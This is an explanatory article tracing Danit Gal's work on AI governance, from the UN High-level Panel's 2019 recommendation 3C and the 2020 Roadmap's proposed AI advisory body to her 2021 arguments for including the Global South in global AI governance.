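# Danit Gal's work on artificial intelligence for the UN digital cooperation agenda

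## The UN panel on digital cooperation and its 2019 proposals on AI

Danit Gal, a researcher in the ethics and governance of technology, led work on artificial intelligence (AI) at the United Nations until December 2020. That work grew out of *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, a report that a panel of outside experts delivered to Secretary-General António Guterres on 10 June 2019. The report covered digital cooperation, the UN's term for working together on the social, ethical, legal and economic effects of digital technology. Its recommendation 3C dealt with AI, though its wording left gaps. Guterres responded a year later with his Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, under which Gal led the UN's AI work, according to the OECD's profile *Danit Gal*.

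### Gal's career before the UN

Gal began her career in cyber-security, studying how terrorists use technology, according to BXAI's *Danit Gal*, a profile from a 2018 summer programme where she spoke. In Beijing, she was a Yenching Scholar at Peking University and advised Tsinghua University's iCenter on international strategy. She then became a project assistant professor at Keio University in Tokyo, a post that ended on 31 March 2019, according to Keio University's *KGRI Project Members Introduction Index*. A World Government Summit biography from her time at Keio also lists an associate fellowship at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and an affiliation with Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Princeton CITP's *Danit Gal* describes her interest as strategic technology planning, particularly in East Asia, and its impact on developing regions.

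Alongside these posts, Gal chaired the group drafting P7009, a technical standard for fail-safe design from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that sets many of the world's engineering standards. A fail-safe system stops or enters a harmless state when part of it breaks. Railway air brakes, for example, clamp on when they lose pressure. The document that authorised the project, IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017), names Gal as chair. It states that an autonomous system that keeps running after a malfunction can harm its users, society and the environment, and that developers lacked clear criteria for shutting one down. The planned standard would include procedures for testing and certifying how safely a system fails, on a scale from weak to strong. *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard*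 (Farrell, Luckcuck, Pullum and colleagues, 2021), which Gal co-wrote, traces malfunctions to worn components, stresses in the operating environment and flaws in the system's model of its surroundings.

IEEE had expected the project to produce a final draft by October 2019, but members voted on it only between November 2023 and March 2024, according to Wallace's *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, an introduction to the literature behind the standard. IEEE (2024) published the standard on 5 July 2024 as IEEE 7009-2024 and lists it as active. Gal had become vice chair of the group by the time of her UN post, and Kenneth Wallace now chairs it. In November 2024 IEEE authorised a follow-on project, *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, on how to intervene when a system behaves anomalously in operation.

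### The Panel and its consultations

Guterres convened the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation in July 2018. Amandeep Gill, the Indian ambassador who co-led its secretariat, told UN News that month that the Panel would explore what digital technology could do for the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030, and examine the risks to human rights, privacy and equity (*It's high time tech community tackled digital challenge together*, 2018). A United Nations fact sheet gave a more political reason. International cooperation was being hindered by trade disputes, distrust, the race for advantage in future technologies and the habit of handling digital issues separately, and the Panel was meant to make a zero-sum contest less likely.

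UN documents distinguish multilateral processes, which run between governments, usually through an international organisation, from multi-stakeholder processes, which also include companies, civil society, academics and technical bodies. The Panel was multi-stakeholder, and its members served in a personal capacity. Its chairs were the American philanthropist Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The other 18 members, listed on the United Nations' page *High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, included government ministers from Botswana, Norway and the United Arab Emirates, the economist Jean Tirole, and Vinton Cerf of Google, who co-designed the Internet's basic protocols.

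Several panel members had direct experience with AI. Yuichiro Anzai chaired the Japanese government's strategic council on AI technology, and Kira Radinsky directed data science at eBay. Sophie Soowon Eom had founded Solidware, which used machine learning to help lenders and insurers predict risk. Edson Prestes was a professor of informatics in Brazil.

The Panel had about nine months for its work and met in person in New York in September 2018, in Geneva in January 2019 and in Helsinki in April. Digital Watch's *The UN High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation* describes the activities between those meetings, which included an open call for contributions from October 2018, online town halls on the first Monday of each month, and visits to Silicon Valley, China, India, Kenya, Belgium and Israel. There were also regional discussions for Africa, held with the African Union Commission and several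 other bodies, and for Latin America and the Caribbean. The Panel counted 125 engagement activities, 167 written submissions and more than 4,000 participants from 104 states in its report.

Those totals measure reach but are a poor measure of influence, since a person who sat through one workshop counts as much as one who helped with a draft. The Panel admitted that the people it had heard from were disproportionately male and Western. This imbalance matters because the proposals were meant to apply everywhere. The Panel's own membership was more balanced. Eleven of the 20 members were women, and eleven came from outside Western Europe, North America and Australia, if Estonia counts as Western: five from Asia and the Middle East, three from Africa, two from Latin America and one from Russia.

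Gill ran the secretariat with Jovan Kurbalija, a Serbian specialist in Internet governance. Gal is not listed in the report's annex of secretariat and support staff, and no source was found showing that she made a submission, took part in the consultations or contributed to the Panel's work in any other way. Her documented role begins with the follow-up, which Guterres gave to the office of Under-Secretary-General Fabrizio Hochschild.

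### Recommendation 3C

The Panel made five groups of recommendations and put AI in the third, on human rights and human agency. None were binding, because an advisory panel cannot create legal duties. Recommendation 3C could bind a developer or a state only if someone else wrote its requirements into a law, a contract or a technical standard.

In recommendation 3C, the Panel first calls for "autonomous intelligent systems" to be designed so that their decisions can be explained. Developers would have to plan for this from the start of a project. A lender's credit-scoring model, for instance, would have to be simple enough for a person to follow, or come with a way to reconstruct why it rejected an applicant. The Panel did not specify who should receive the explanation. An applicant wants to know what to change, a regulator wants to know whether the model treats groups differently, and an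 engineer wants to find the fault, so one explanation will rarely serve all of them. The Panel also set no test of an explanation's accuracy. With large neural networks, methods that explain a decision after the fact give an approximation, which can sound convincing and still misdescribe what the model computed. The recommendation refers to "autonomous intelligent systems" in one sentence and "AI systems" in the next without defining either, so a scoring model that only advises a loan officer might fall under one term but not the other.

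The same sentence makes humans accountable for the use of these systems. To put this into practice, a state would need liability rules that name the responsible party, and developers and operators would need records that show who did what. The wording covers use but not design, so if a hospital's diagnostic software fails because of how the vendor trained it, accountability would seem to fall on the doctor or the hospital. The wording also leaves open whether "humans" means individuals or the organisations that employ them, and whether a person can fairly answer for a system they had no real chance to override.

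3C also calls for audits and certification schemes to check that AI systems comply with engineering and ethical standards. Developers would have to show outsiders their test results, and probably their data and code. States would have to decide who may act as an auditor, whether certification is compulsory, and what happens to a product that fails. 3C leaves these questions open. A more basic problem in 2019 was that many of the standards did not exist yet. P7009, for example, whose scope included the kind of graded certification the Panel had in mind, took seven years from authorisation to publication, even though it dealt with a fairly narrow engineering question. Compliance with ethical standards is harder to certify, because an auditor first needs something to measure.

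The Panel wanted these standards to come from both "multi-stakeholder and multilateral approaches", which differ in who makes the decisions. In IEEE's multi-stakeholder process, volunteers draft the text and, in the case of P7009, individuals voted on it. Governments had no special standing. In a multilateral negotiation, governments decide, and engineers and companies advise at most. Engineers know what is feasible, but only states can make a rule binding on their territory. 3C gives no order of precedence if the two approaches produce different answers.

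The shortest and firmest sentence is "Life and death decisions should not be delegated to machines." It applies most plainly to weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. A state following it would keep a person in charge of each use of lethal force, and a developer would have to build the system to wait for that person. It is unclear, however, what counts as delegation. An officer who has two seconds to veto a machine's choice has arguably delegated it already. Read literally, the sentence would also cover software that ranks patients for intensive care, and even a car's emergency brake, which saves lives because it acts before the driver can. Fail-safe mechanisms of the sort Gal's group worked on often depend on the same speed. The Panel must have intended a narrower reading, perhaps one limited to deliberate choices to kill or to withhold care, but it did not supply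 one.

Recommendation 3C ends by calling for more cooperation among many stakeholders to think through how such standards, and principles such as transparency and non-bias, should work in different social settings. The mention of social settings is sensible, because a hiring tool can be unbiased in that it accepts equal shares of two groups or in that it makes equally many mistakes about each. If the groups differ in the trait it predicts, it generally can't do both, and which matters more may well depend on the country and the use. But the recommendation gives little practical direction, since it has no deadline, budget or responsible body. Other recommendations set a date, such as affordable access to digital networks for every adult by 2030, or named who should act, such as a human rights review by the Secretary-General and cooperation by social media companies with governments and rights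 experts.

In a commentary published by the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a writer who had welcomed the Panel's creation summed up the whole report as a call for everyone to work together for the common good. The summary is a little unfair to 3C, whose sentences on explanation and on lethal decisions take a position, but it fits the closing call rather well.

### Three architectures and a possible envoy

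3C left open who would do the work, a question the Panel took up in the report's chapter on global mechanisms. The Panel thought existing arrangements for digital cooperation had gaps and offered three models for filling them, but did not choose between them.

The first model, IGF Plus, would strengthen the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting with no power to take decisions. The forum would gain, among other things, a unit to help draft policies and a help desk for governments and others seeking advice. The Distributed Co-Governance Architecture would copy the way technical bodies run the Internet. Loose networks of experts and interested parties would form around a problem and design norms, which governments and companies could then adopt. The Digital Commons Architecture was modelled on how states handle shared domains such as the sea and outer space. It would divide the field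 into tracks, each under a lead organisation, with the UN providing light coordination and a regular meeting to compare results.

The choice among the three models would have determined whether the missing AI standards came from a drafting unit attached to a UN forum, a self-organised network of engineers and companies, or an AI track under a lead agency. All three models relied on voluntary adoption, so turning the sentence about life and death decisions into law would still have required a treaty or national legislation.

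The Panel asked Guterres to urgently open a consultation on the three models. It suggested as a first goal a "Global Commitment for Digital Cooperation" to mark the UN's 75th anniversary in 2020. The recommendation mentions a technology envoy only briefly, saying that as part of the process "we understand that the UN Secretary-General may appoint a Technology Envoy". It ties the post to the consultation on new mechanisms and gives it no powers, staff or specific duty on AI.

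## Gal as the UN's AI lead and the Roadmap of 2020

Before the UN had a technology envoy, Gal worked in the office of Fabrizio Hochschild, the Special Adviser who ran both the preparations for the UN's 75th anniversary in 2020 and the follow-up to the Panel. In *AI Principles to Practice* (Ema, Gal and colleagues, 2021), the English version of a special issue by the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, the editor, Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo, introduced her as Technology Advisor and AI Lead in Hochschild's office until the end of December 2020.

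### Gal's post and its dates

No source found says when Gal started at the UN. Her Keio post ended in March 2019, when the Panel was still at work, and the earliest dated evidence of her at the UN is from September 2020. She could have joined at any point between those dates, so it is unclear whether she was in post while Guterres's staff wrote the Roadmap, which he presented in June 2020.

Guterres announced in the United Nations' *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (2020) that he intended to appoint an Envoy on Technology in 2021. The Envoy would advise the UN's leaders on trends in technology and be a first point of contact for governments, companies and civil society. The Envoy's office later took over leading the Roadmap's implementation, according to the United Nations' *About the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies*. Gal had left the UN by then. Ema wrote of her UN post in the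 past tense in March 2021, and the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York where Gal spoke that month, also lists it as a previous position. By that month, Gal had taken up a visiting fellowship at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, alongside her fellowship at Cambridge.

The OECD profile of Gal, which dates from her time in the job, and Ema both place her in Hochschild's office. They are better evidence than two listings that describe her role differently. Keio University's Cyber Civilization Research Center (CCRC) lists her as Technology Advisor to the Panel itself, and the programme for an online panel in September 2020 runs her title together with Hochschild's, so that she appears to be the Special Adviser. Readers sometimes assume that she served in the Envoy's office, but no source found shows that she held a post there.

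### The AI round table

After the Panel reported, the UN Secretariat contacted member states and more than 300 organisations. Over 100 replied, some offering to lead or join discussions of particular recommendations. Hochschild's office then coordinated eight online round tables of volunteers, five covering one recommendation each and three covering two. Each was led by "champions" who, according to the United Nations, were chosen for experience, earlier engagement with the Panel, and diversity of region and type of organisation.

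Recommendation 3C had its own round table, with six champions: the governments of Finland and France; UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific agency; Global Pulse, the UN's data initiative; the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology; and Hochschild's own office. His office, which employed Gal, ran the overall process and also helped lead the discussion on AI. It championed only two other round tables, on digital security and on the architecture for cooperation.

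Another 46 participants joined them, according to the list annexed to the Roadmap. Nine were governments: Brazil, Canada, Ghana, Italy, Malaysia, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea and Switzerland. DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI took part, as did IEEE, the International Organization for Standardization and the free-expression group Article 19. The list includes American companies and two Beijing institutions, but not the governments of the United States or China.

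Participants from the Global South included Brazil, Ghana and Malaysia, as well as Makerere University in Uganda, Ghana's data protection commission and the Wadhwani Institute for AI in India. But no government from the Global South led the round table as a champion, although Uganda, Sierra Leone, Mexico and Uruguay championed others. This is awkward because the group's main complaint turned out to be that developing countries were absent from discussions of AI.

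No minutes of the AI round table were found. The best account of its conclusions is *Global AI governance at the UN*, by the Future of Life Institute, one of the champions. The institute recalls that the six champions together recommended a multi-stakeholder advisory body on global AI cooperation, which would build capacity worldwide for developing and using AI, address the lack of representation in global discussions, and use AI for the Sustainable Development Goals. Hochschild's office had therefore helped to recommend a body that it would soon have to set up. The institute wrote its account some years later and had an interest in how its own role was presented, but the United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence*, a one-page summary of the Roadmap's AI proposals, lists the same three tasks in almost the same words.

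### Three gaps and a weapons ban

Guterres presented the Roadmap on 11 June 2020. The United Nations (2020) had already issued the text to the General Assembly as document A/74/821, dated 29 May. Its section on AI, less than two pages long, opens with the technology's uses, from navigation to genome sequencing, and a forecast that AI would add nearly $4 trillion in value to global markets by 2022. Guterres warned of weapons that might kill without human intervention and of "deepfakes", synthetic media that people had used to sway public opinion. He also wrote that 3C had drawn hundreds of responses. This figure is odd unless it counts individual comments, because the Panel's whole report drew only about a hundred replies.

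Guterres then described three gaps in the governance of AI. The first was that developing countries were largely absent from the most prominent forums, or poorly represented in them, despite having much to gain from AI. An endnote gives examples of these forums, including the Global Partnership on AI, a coalition of mainly like-minded states, and the Partnership on AI, which brought its corporate founders together with civil society. Guterres offered UNESCO's work on AI ethics as an example of how the UN could include more countries.

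Coordination was also lacking. Guterres counted more than 160 sets of principles on AI ethics and governance, issued by organisations, countries and international bodies, with no common platform to bring them together. This is hardest on outsiders, such as a ministry in a small country that wants to write its own rules. It has to find these texts, compare them and work out which ones anyone follows, usually without having had a say in any of them.

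Finally, public sectors needed more capacity and expertise, both to oversee AI and to use it for the Sustainable Development Goals. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for information and communication technologies, already ran an annual summit, AI for Good, for this purpose. Guterres thought opportunities were still being missed without a broader, more systematic effort.

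All three gaps concern who takes part in governing AI and how well equipped they are, not the content of the rules. Guterres treated the surplus of principles as a problem of access, which it partly is, but he did not ask where the 160 texts conflict or which should prevail. A country could take part in every forum and still face that question. The section does include one substantive limit, taken from his earlier call to action on human rights, that facial recognition, digital identification and related technologies must not erode rights, deepen inequality or worsen discrimination.

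Guterres went further on weapons, quoting the Panel's sentence on life and death decisions and writing that it matched his own call for a global ban on lethal autonomous weapons. This reading was narrower than the wording required, since it left out systems such as triage software and emergency brakes. It also gave the sentence more force, because a ban would need binding international law. Guterres noted that states were already discussing the matter under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. He proposed no further step, and the ban is not among the actions on AI at the end of the Roadmap.

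### From audits to an advisory body

The Roadmap gives the full text of 3C only in an endnote, as something the Panel believed. The table compares what 3C calls for with the Roadmap's main text on AI.

| Demand in 3C | Main text of the Roadmap on AI |
|---|---|
| Explainable decisions | No mention |
| Human accountability | No direct mention, but a call for more public-sector capacity for national oversight |
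| Audits and certification | The advisory body could exchange views on "compliance efforts" |
| Engineering and ethical standards | The advisory body could exchange views on standardisation |
| No delegation of life and death decisions to machines | Guterres quotes the sentence and links it to a weapons ban |
| Wider cooperation on applying standards | An advisory body of governments, UN entities, companies, academics and civil society |

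The Roadmap weakened the Panel's proposal for audits more than its other proposals. The Panel had wanted outside checks on developers, but Guterres proposed only a forum for discussing compliance.

The advisory body was the only action Guterres proposed in the AI part of his plan. It would advise him and "the international community" on AI that was trustworthy, based on human rights, safe, sustainable and conducive to peace. It could also spread best practices and publicise the work of UN agencies, while respecting existing mandates. Guterres set no size, budget, deadline or method for choosing members, and gave the body no binding powers. He listed the types of member as states, UN entities, interested companies, academic institutions and civil society groups, so institutions would have held the seats. The body he eventually formed in October 2023 instead consisted of people serving in a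 personal capacity, according to the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024).

After the Roadmap came out, Hochschild gave some of the reasoning in an interview with the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (KAS), a German political foundation. He said that work on AI was fragmented and that developing countries had too little part in it, so the new body would help connect existing initiatives. Asked whether a global standard would build trust, he replied that countries first had to agree on what "trustworthy" AI meant. He added that accountability mechanisms belong mainly to national institutions. He said the UN could bring the parties together, and could go further where member states supported that, as they had on disarmament and conflict diamonds.

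This is a fair account of what a UN office can do, since Hochschild could not impose an audit on anyone, but it doesn't fully explain why the demand disappeared. The Panel had not asked the UN to carry out the audits, so Guterres could have repeated the call as an appeal to others. The AI actions contain no such appeal, although on human rights he called on states to put those rights at the centre of technology laws and on company leaders to take specific steps to protect privacy.

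UNESCO's parallel work may partly explain the Roadmap's omissions. In November 2019, UNESCO's member states asked it to prepare a global recommendation on the ethics of AI, and it published a first draft in May 2020. The United Nations System Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes on its virtual consultation* (2020) records that Hochschild's office, where Gal worked, was one of twelve UN bodies in the group that drafted the UN system's joint comments. At the committee's meeting that July, several members wanted UNESCO to be bolder and to press for a stronger international legal framework, while others asked for more emphasis on accountability, transparency and impact assessments. Much of the substance missing from the Roadmap was therefore under discussion elsewhere in the UN, but no source found states that Guterres left it out for that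 reason.

By September 2020 work on the advisory body had begun. ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2020*, a catalogue of about 260 projects, lists the body as "in establishment", coordinated by Hochschild's office. The office was consulting governments, companies and others on the body's creation. The entry mentions a map of AI initiatives around the world and a repository of research for the body to use. The map was a practical response to the problem of 160 scattered sets of principles. The only contact listed is "Ms Danit Gal, Technology Advisor". The entry confusingly has the title of a seminar on privacy, apparently copied from the UN human rights office's pages.

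Hochschild sounded firmer in public that month. At a UN event on 24 September, he argued that AI needed regulation to prevent harmful uses, according to Digital Watch's *Accelerating progress towards the SDGs with AI* (2020). He said predictive systems had made famine prevention in Somalia and Bangladesh far more cost-effective, but blamed social media algorithms for spreading misinformation that had led to deaths during the pandemic. He called for human rights safeguards and for states, companies and civil society to share best practices and principles, which was close to the advisory body's brief.

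### Reactions in 2020

In *Can the UN Roadmap on Digital Cooperation Improve our Digital Future?*, published the day after the launch, Ruma Mandal (2020), a specialist in international law at the London think tank Chatham House, welcomed the change of pace and ambition. She argued that the OECD, the World Economic Forum and the technology companies' own alliances lacked the legitimacy that the UN gets from its global membership. She also praised Guterres for being frank about the exclusion of developing countries, and took hope from the number of smaller states and non-profits among the champions and participants. That hope fits the round tables as a whole better than the one on AI, whose only government champions were Finland and France.

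Her doubts were about politics, since a UN that wanted to bring coherence to technology governance would have to deal with profound differences between democratic and authoritarian governments. Mandal saw the effect of those differences in the Roadmap, where Guterres seemed to "park" the choice among the Panel's three models for digital cooperation by noting that discussions were still going on. The advisory body would face the same difficulty, since states that disagree about surveillance will probably disagree about what makes AI trustworthy or respectful of human rights.

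Digital Watch ranked the Roadmap's promises by the strength of their verbs, in an analysis carried by eTrade for all, a partnership that supports e-commerce in developing countries. Guterres wrote "I will establish" about a coalition on digital inclusion, which ranked first, and "I intend to appoint" about the Envoy, which ranked lower. He wrote "I intend to establish" about the AI advisory body, so by this measure it was a weaker commitment than the coalition.

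Governments responded in more general terms in their declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary, on 21 September 2020. They pledged to improve digital cooperation and agreed that the UN could provide a platform for all stakeholders to discuss it. This supported the role of convener that Guterres had chosen.

### Gal's share in the work

The Roadmap is a report of the Secretary-General, and no individual drafter signed it. The annex on the round tables lists institutions, not individuals, so it doesn't show who spoke for Hochschild's office. None of the UN texts found from these years credits Gal as an author.

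There is still good evidence that she led the UN's work on AI under the Roadmap. The OECD and the Carnegie Council both say so, though their profiles share enough wording to suggest a common source, probably a biography she supplied. The ITU catalogue is stronger evidence because it is a UN publication and names her in connection with a specific project. It supports crediting her with a leading part in the effort to set up the advisory body in the second half of 2020, but not with the idea for the body, which the Future of Life Institute attributes to all six champions.

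Gal worked with three of the institutions that took part in the round table. She had chaired a standards group at IEEE and advised Tsinghua University, and by early 2021 she sat on the executive committee of a network at the Beijing Academy of AI. She may have brought them in, but each was prominent enough to be an obvious choice without her, and she may not yet have joined the office when the invitations went out.

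Her public appearances for the office are also thinly documented. ITU's *High-level Dialogue* (2020) lists her on a UNESCO panel about AI and the pandemic on 8 September, with speakers from the World Bank, the World Health Organization and the Egyptian government, but includes none of her remarks. Her arguments for inclusive AI governance date from early 2021, when she no longer spoke for the UN.

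## Gal's case for inclusive AI governance in 2021

On 23 March 2021, almost three months after leaving the UN, Gal gave a talk on who should govern AI at the first online session of the International Congress for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence. The congress, which had no power to make rules, met online after the pandemic prevented a meeting planned for Prague in April 2020. The transcript, the Carnegie Council's *Catalyzing Cooperation* (2021), is the fullest statement found of her views on international AI governance, although she spoke for only a few minutes and gave few examples.

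Gal had published her central complaint once before, while still at the UN. In a signed foreword to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), she praised the institute for following how people put principles into practice, but wrote that its reports, like most AI ethics initiatives, were "mostly Western-focused and facing". She wrote that many people were still struggling to understand what AI ethics meant, and blamed digital divides, "colonial technology exports" and closed-door conversations. She said this problem was the reason for the UN's proposed advisory body, a mission she felt privileged to "help shape and support". This is her own account, but it is consistent with the ITU catalogue, which named her as the project's contact. She did not mention the advisory body in the March talk. No text of any other talk or paper by her on the UN's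 AI work turned up.

### Who is affected and who writes the rules

Gal began by saying that AI crosses borders, which makes it "effectively everyone's problem". For example, a company can train a hiring model on one country's data and sell it in fifty others. Trisha Ray of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, gave more detail at the congress's second session in April. According to the transcript, the Carnegie Council's *ICGAI* (2021), she argued that the laws, culture and language of a technology giant's home country affect how it develops AI, and that governments of small markets may lack the leverage to obtain even their own citizens' data.

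This gives outsiders a stake in the rules, but it doesn't settle how much say each should have, or on which issues. A rule on one city's parking cameras, for example, concerns few people elsewhere. Gal partly allowed for this by saying that domestic regulation must respond to local values, while international rules have to accommodate many sets of values without becoming too vague.

She then said that many initiatives first bring together participants with shared values and needs, reach a consensus, and later admit countries that agree to align with it. The next speaker, Raja Chatila, apparently unintentionally gave a clear example in the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), where he co-chaired a working group. GPAI had started with 15 countries in June 2020 and added four by the end of the year. To join, a country had to agree to the OECD's principles on AI, which most countries outside the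 OECD had no part in writing.

Gal also said that inclusion often appears as an afterthought. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy acknowledged this problem in her own group's comparison of AI policies in 30 countries. The group had picked 25 of them by the size of their economies, and she promised better coverage of the Global South in the next edition. Xue Lan, who chaired China's expert committee on AI governance, complained of "small circles" that shut out critical players and asked for latecomers to be heard. But China was objecting as a leading developer of AI, while Gal was mainly concerned with countries that had much less power to object.

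### Whether more participants slow agreement

Gal called it a misconception that more participants make consensus harder to reach and the work less effective. She offered no example or study in support, and her view conflicts with the basic logic of negotiation. If every member must consent, adding a country can't enlarge the set of texts that all members accept and may shrink it, provided that nobody's preferences change and there is only one issue to settle.

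Amandeep Gill, who had co-led the Panel's secretariat, acknowledged the difficulty after becoming the UN's technology envoy. In the Carnegie Council's *Technology Governance and the Role of Multilateralism, with Amandeep Singh Gill*, Wendell Wallach, the congress's lead organiser, asked him why progress at the UN was so slow. Gill answered that the sovereign equality of states gives every country a say, but with a trade-off.

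A large group can get around the problem by trading across issues, so that one government accepts audits in return for help with training its regulators. It can also vote by majority, and discussion may change what governments want. Drafting speed is also a poor measure of effectiveness if the countries left out later ignore the text. Doris Leuthard, a former president of Switzerland and a member of the Panel, told the congress that her country's habit of consulting citizens on its laws had produced better results, though she did not claim that it made decisions faster.

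The history of nuclear governance partly supports Gal's case. At the April session Zlatko Lagumdzija, a former prime minister of Bosnia and Herzegovina, recalled that the UN founded an Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, disbanded it six years later amid the Cold War, and did not have a functioning agency until 1957. The commission had about a dozen members, so its failure had more to do with the rivalry between two of them than with its size. But a small group of mostly Western states wrote the first draft of the later agency's statute, which is the method Gal criticised.

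UNESCO is a better example for Gal's claim. Its 193 member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021, two years after asking for one. The European Union, with 27 members, took more than three years to take its AI Act from proposal to entry into force. The difference is probably mostly because the EU was making binding law and UNESCO was not. Gal's claim therefore looks reasonable for voluntary principles, which were the main product of AI governance in 2021, but much less reasonable for rules that governments would have to enforce.

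### Walled regulatory gardens

Gal warned that if exclusion continued, the initiatives could become "walled regulatory gardens" by the time countries of the Global South asked to join. In computing, a walled garden is a closed service whose owner decides what users can reach. She said developed countries should learn from the "painful experience" of Internet access in the developing world, where walled gardens had stifled progress and innovation more than open access had.

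She named no service, but the description fits Free Basics, Facebook's scheme to give people in poorer countries free mobile access to a selection of websites that met its conditions. India's telecoms regulator blocked the scheme in 2016 by banning different prices for different content. Similarly, a country that joins a finished AI regime gets working rules and some useful partners but had no say in what the rules cover.

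The comparison with the Internet is less helpful for deciding what should change. Opening the Internet to more people takes little from those already using it, but an AI partnership that drops its conditions of entry may lose its purpose. If GPAI had admitted governments that rejected the OECD's principles, outsiders would have learned very little from a country's membership about how it treats AI. Gal had a good case against asking countries to accept rules they had no chance to influence, but that case doesn't extend to all conditions of entry.

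Later evidence supports part of her warning. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, write that the EU's AI Act and the OECD and GPAI principles are gaining influence without the participation of most of the countries they study. They also discuss the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules beyond the EU's borders, which can put pressure even on countries that never applied to join anything. They report critics' concerns that such rules fit badly where societies differ or regulators have less capacity to enforce them.

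But the excluded countries have also written their own frameworks. The African Union's AI strategy, published in July 2024, has categories for environmental risks, such as electronic waste and data centres' demand for water, and for risks to African values. The EU's Act instead sorts AI systems by level of risk, from minimal to unacceptable. The Bennett School's *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026), based on 327 official policy documents, rejects the common picture of a US–China race or a struggle for European regulatory dominance. Gal seems to have underestimated how much countries outside the main initiatives would do for themselves, although the African strategy is a good example of the different perspectives she wanted others to consider.

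### Decentralisation and its critics

Gal proposed a "decentralized form" of cooperation, in which many initiatives coexist, work together and give different approaches equal consideration. She called it unrealistic, unreasonable and risky to treat Western norms as international standards, especially for people in the Global South. She was encouraged by the work of UN agencies and the Envoy's office, and by steps that GPAI, the Council of Europe and the OECD were taking. The OECD listed her as a member of its expert group on AI risk and accountability.

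Her proposal is hard to reconcile with the Roadmap, in which Guterres treated scattered initiatives as a problem. In her foreword, Gal herself had counted more than 180 "largely repetitive" sets of principles. Many forums also mean many meetings, and Ray pointed out that the language of proceedings and the cost of attending regularly favour those with the most resources. A large government can send staff to every initiative, but a ministry with two officials working on technology can perhaps follow only two or three properly.

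Even participants who attend regularly may have little influence. The Global Network Initiative's *Mapping Faultlines* describes discussions of what it would take for participants from the Global South to set the agenda rather than just take part. Gal asked for equal consideration but did not explain who would make an established initiative give it.

Wallach shared much of her view. He thought distributed governance was natural because AI affects every part of life, but he feared "a cacophony of competing voices", particularly on international issues where agreement is essential. He proposed a global governance network to help governments, companies and the people affected by AI work together. The idea came from a workshop of 20 to 25 experts organised by Stanford University's Global Digital Policy Incubator.

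Wallach was also more specific than Gal about representation. He objected to "patronizing inclusivity", in which those in power choose who speaks for everyone else, and mentioned proposals for stakeholder groups to elect representatives they trust. He said that the ideas behind the network had contributed to the UN's plan for an advisory body, which the Future of Life Institute's account does not mention. He left open whether the UN could make that body effective or whether the world would need another institution alongside it.

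Leuthard wanted to go further towards common rules. She warned that divergent approaches lead to competing standards and less trust, and hoped countries would agree on a set of norms in a UN charter, which she said "would be my dream". She also called for a digital version of Bretton Woods, the 1944 conference that created the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. She accepted that progress would be gradual, and said the Panel had not proposed a new organisation because setting one up normally takes a lot of time and resources.

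A charter would help a ministry with only two officials, who could follow one negotiation and one text. But in 2021 the most developed intergovernmental principles came from the OECD and the G20, so a charter written quickly might have drawn on them and turned the norms Gal objected to into universal ones.

Eileen Donahoe, who directed the incubator at Stanford, offered a possible answer in April. She argued that human rights already have the status of international law, that people from around the world helped draft the basic texts after the Second World War, and that these rights cover most concerns about AI, from surveillance to the unequal division of its economic benefits. Gal did not discuss human rights in her talk, so it is unclear whether, in referring to "Western-based norms", she was objecting to the principles themselves, the small number of countries that interpret them, or both.

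Gal's best reply would be that initiatives can remain separate if they work in compatible ways. The United Nations University's *AI governance arbitrage* argues that a single global regulator is unlikely, but that countries could make their different regulatory systems work together. It compares this with standard shipping containers, which made trade more efficient without requiring every port to follow the same laws. For instance, a Kenyan regulator could set its own limits for hiring software but accept test results from a South Korean laboratory if both measured errors the same way.

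This would reduce the burden on small administrations and still leave room for local values. It would also bring Gal's position close to Wallach's, and her foreword had ended by inviting readers to help create a "global AI cooperation network". Gill has since expressed a similar view. Devex's *UN tech envoy talks AI governance and the private sector* reports that he wants to connect the relevant players without pretending that one form of governance can suit everyone. But someone still has to choose the common tests. If those tests measure accuracy and leave out electronic waste, the shared system will omit the African Union's priorities, however many initiatives exist.

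### Japan as a test case

In "Japan's Role in Multilateralism on AI Governance", her article in the special issue by Ema and colleagues, Gal presented Japan as a country that had helped shape the international consensus on AI while keeping a distinctive culture around the technology at home. The contributors had about a month to write, over the New Year holidays, so she probably worked on the article just as she was leaving the UN.

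Japan had backed the OECD's May 2019 recommendations and played a key part in turning them into the G20's AI principles, adopted in Tsukuba that June. It sat on GPAI's steering committee and co-chaired its working group on the future of work. Japan was also an observer on the Council of Europe's AI committee and funded a publication on regulation for it.

Gal argued that people in Japan were unusually willing to accept AI as a social partner. She connected this with Buddhist and Shinto traditions, in which objects may have a spiritual nature, and with decades of stories about friendly robots. She cited an android that delivered sermons at a Buddhist temple and a chatbot, modelled on a seven-year-old boy, that received residency in Shibuya, a district of Tokyo. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence wrote in its 2017 guidelines that an AI system must follow the same ethical rules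 as the society's members to become "a member or a quasi-member of society". Gal also cited more than 3,700 people who had sought certificates of marriage to a holographic character.

These examples show that some institutions and individuals were open to the idea, but not how common that openness was. A local government can give a chatbot residency for publicity, and a few thousand symbolic marriages are weak evidence of attitudes in a country of more than 120 million people. Gal cited no survey of public attitudes. Her evidence on economic motives is stronger, since Japan's population had fallen for nine years in a row and automation could replace some of the missing workers.

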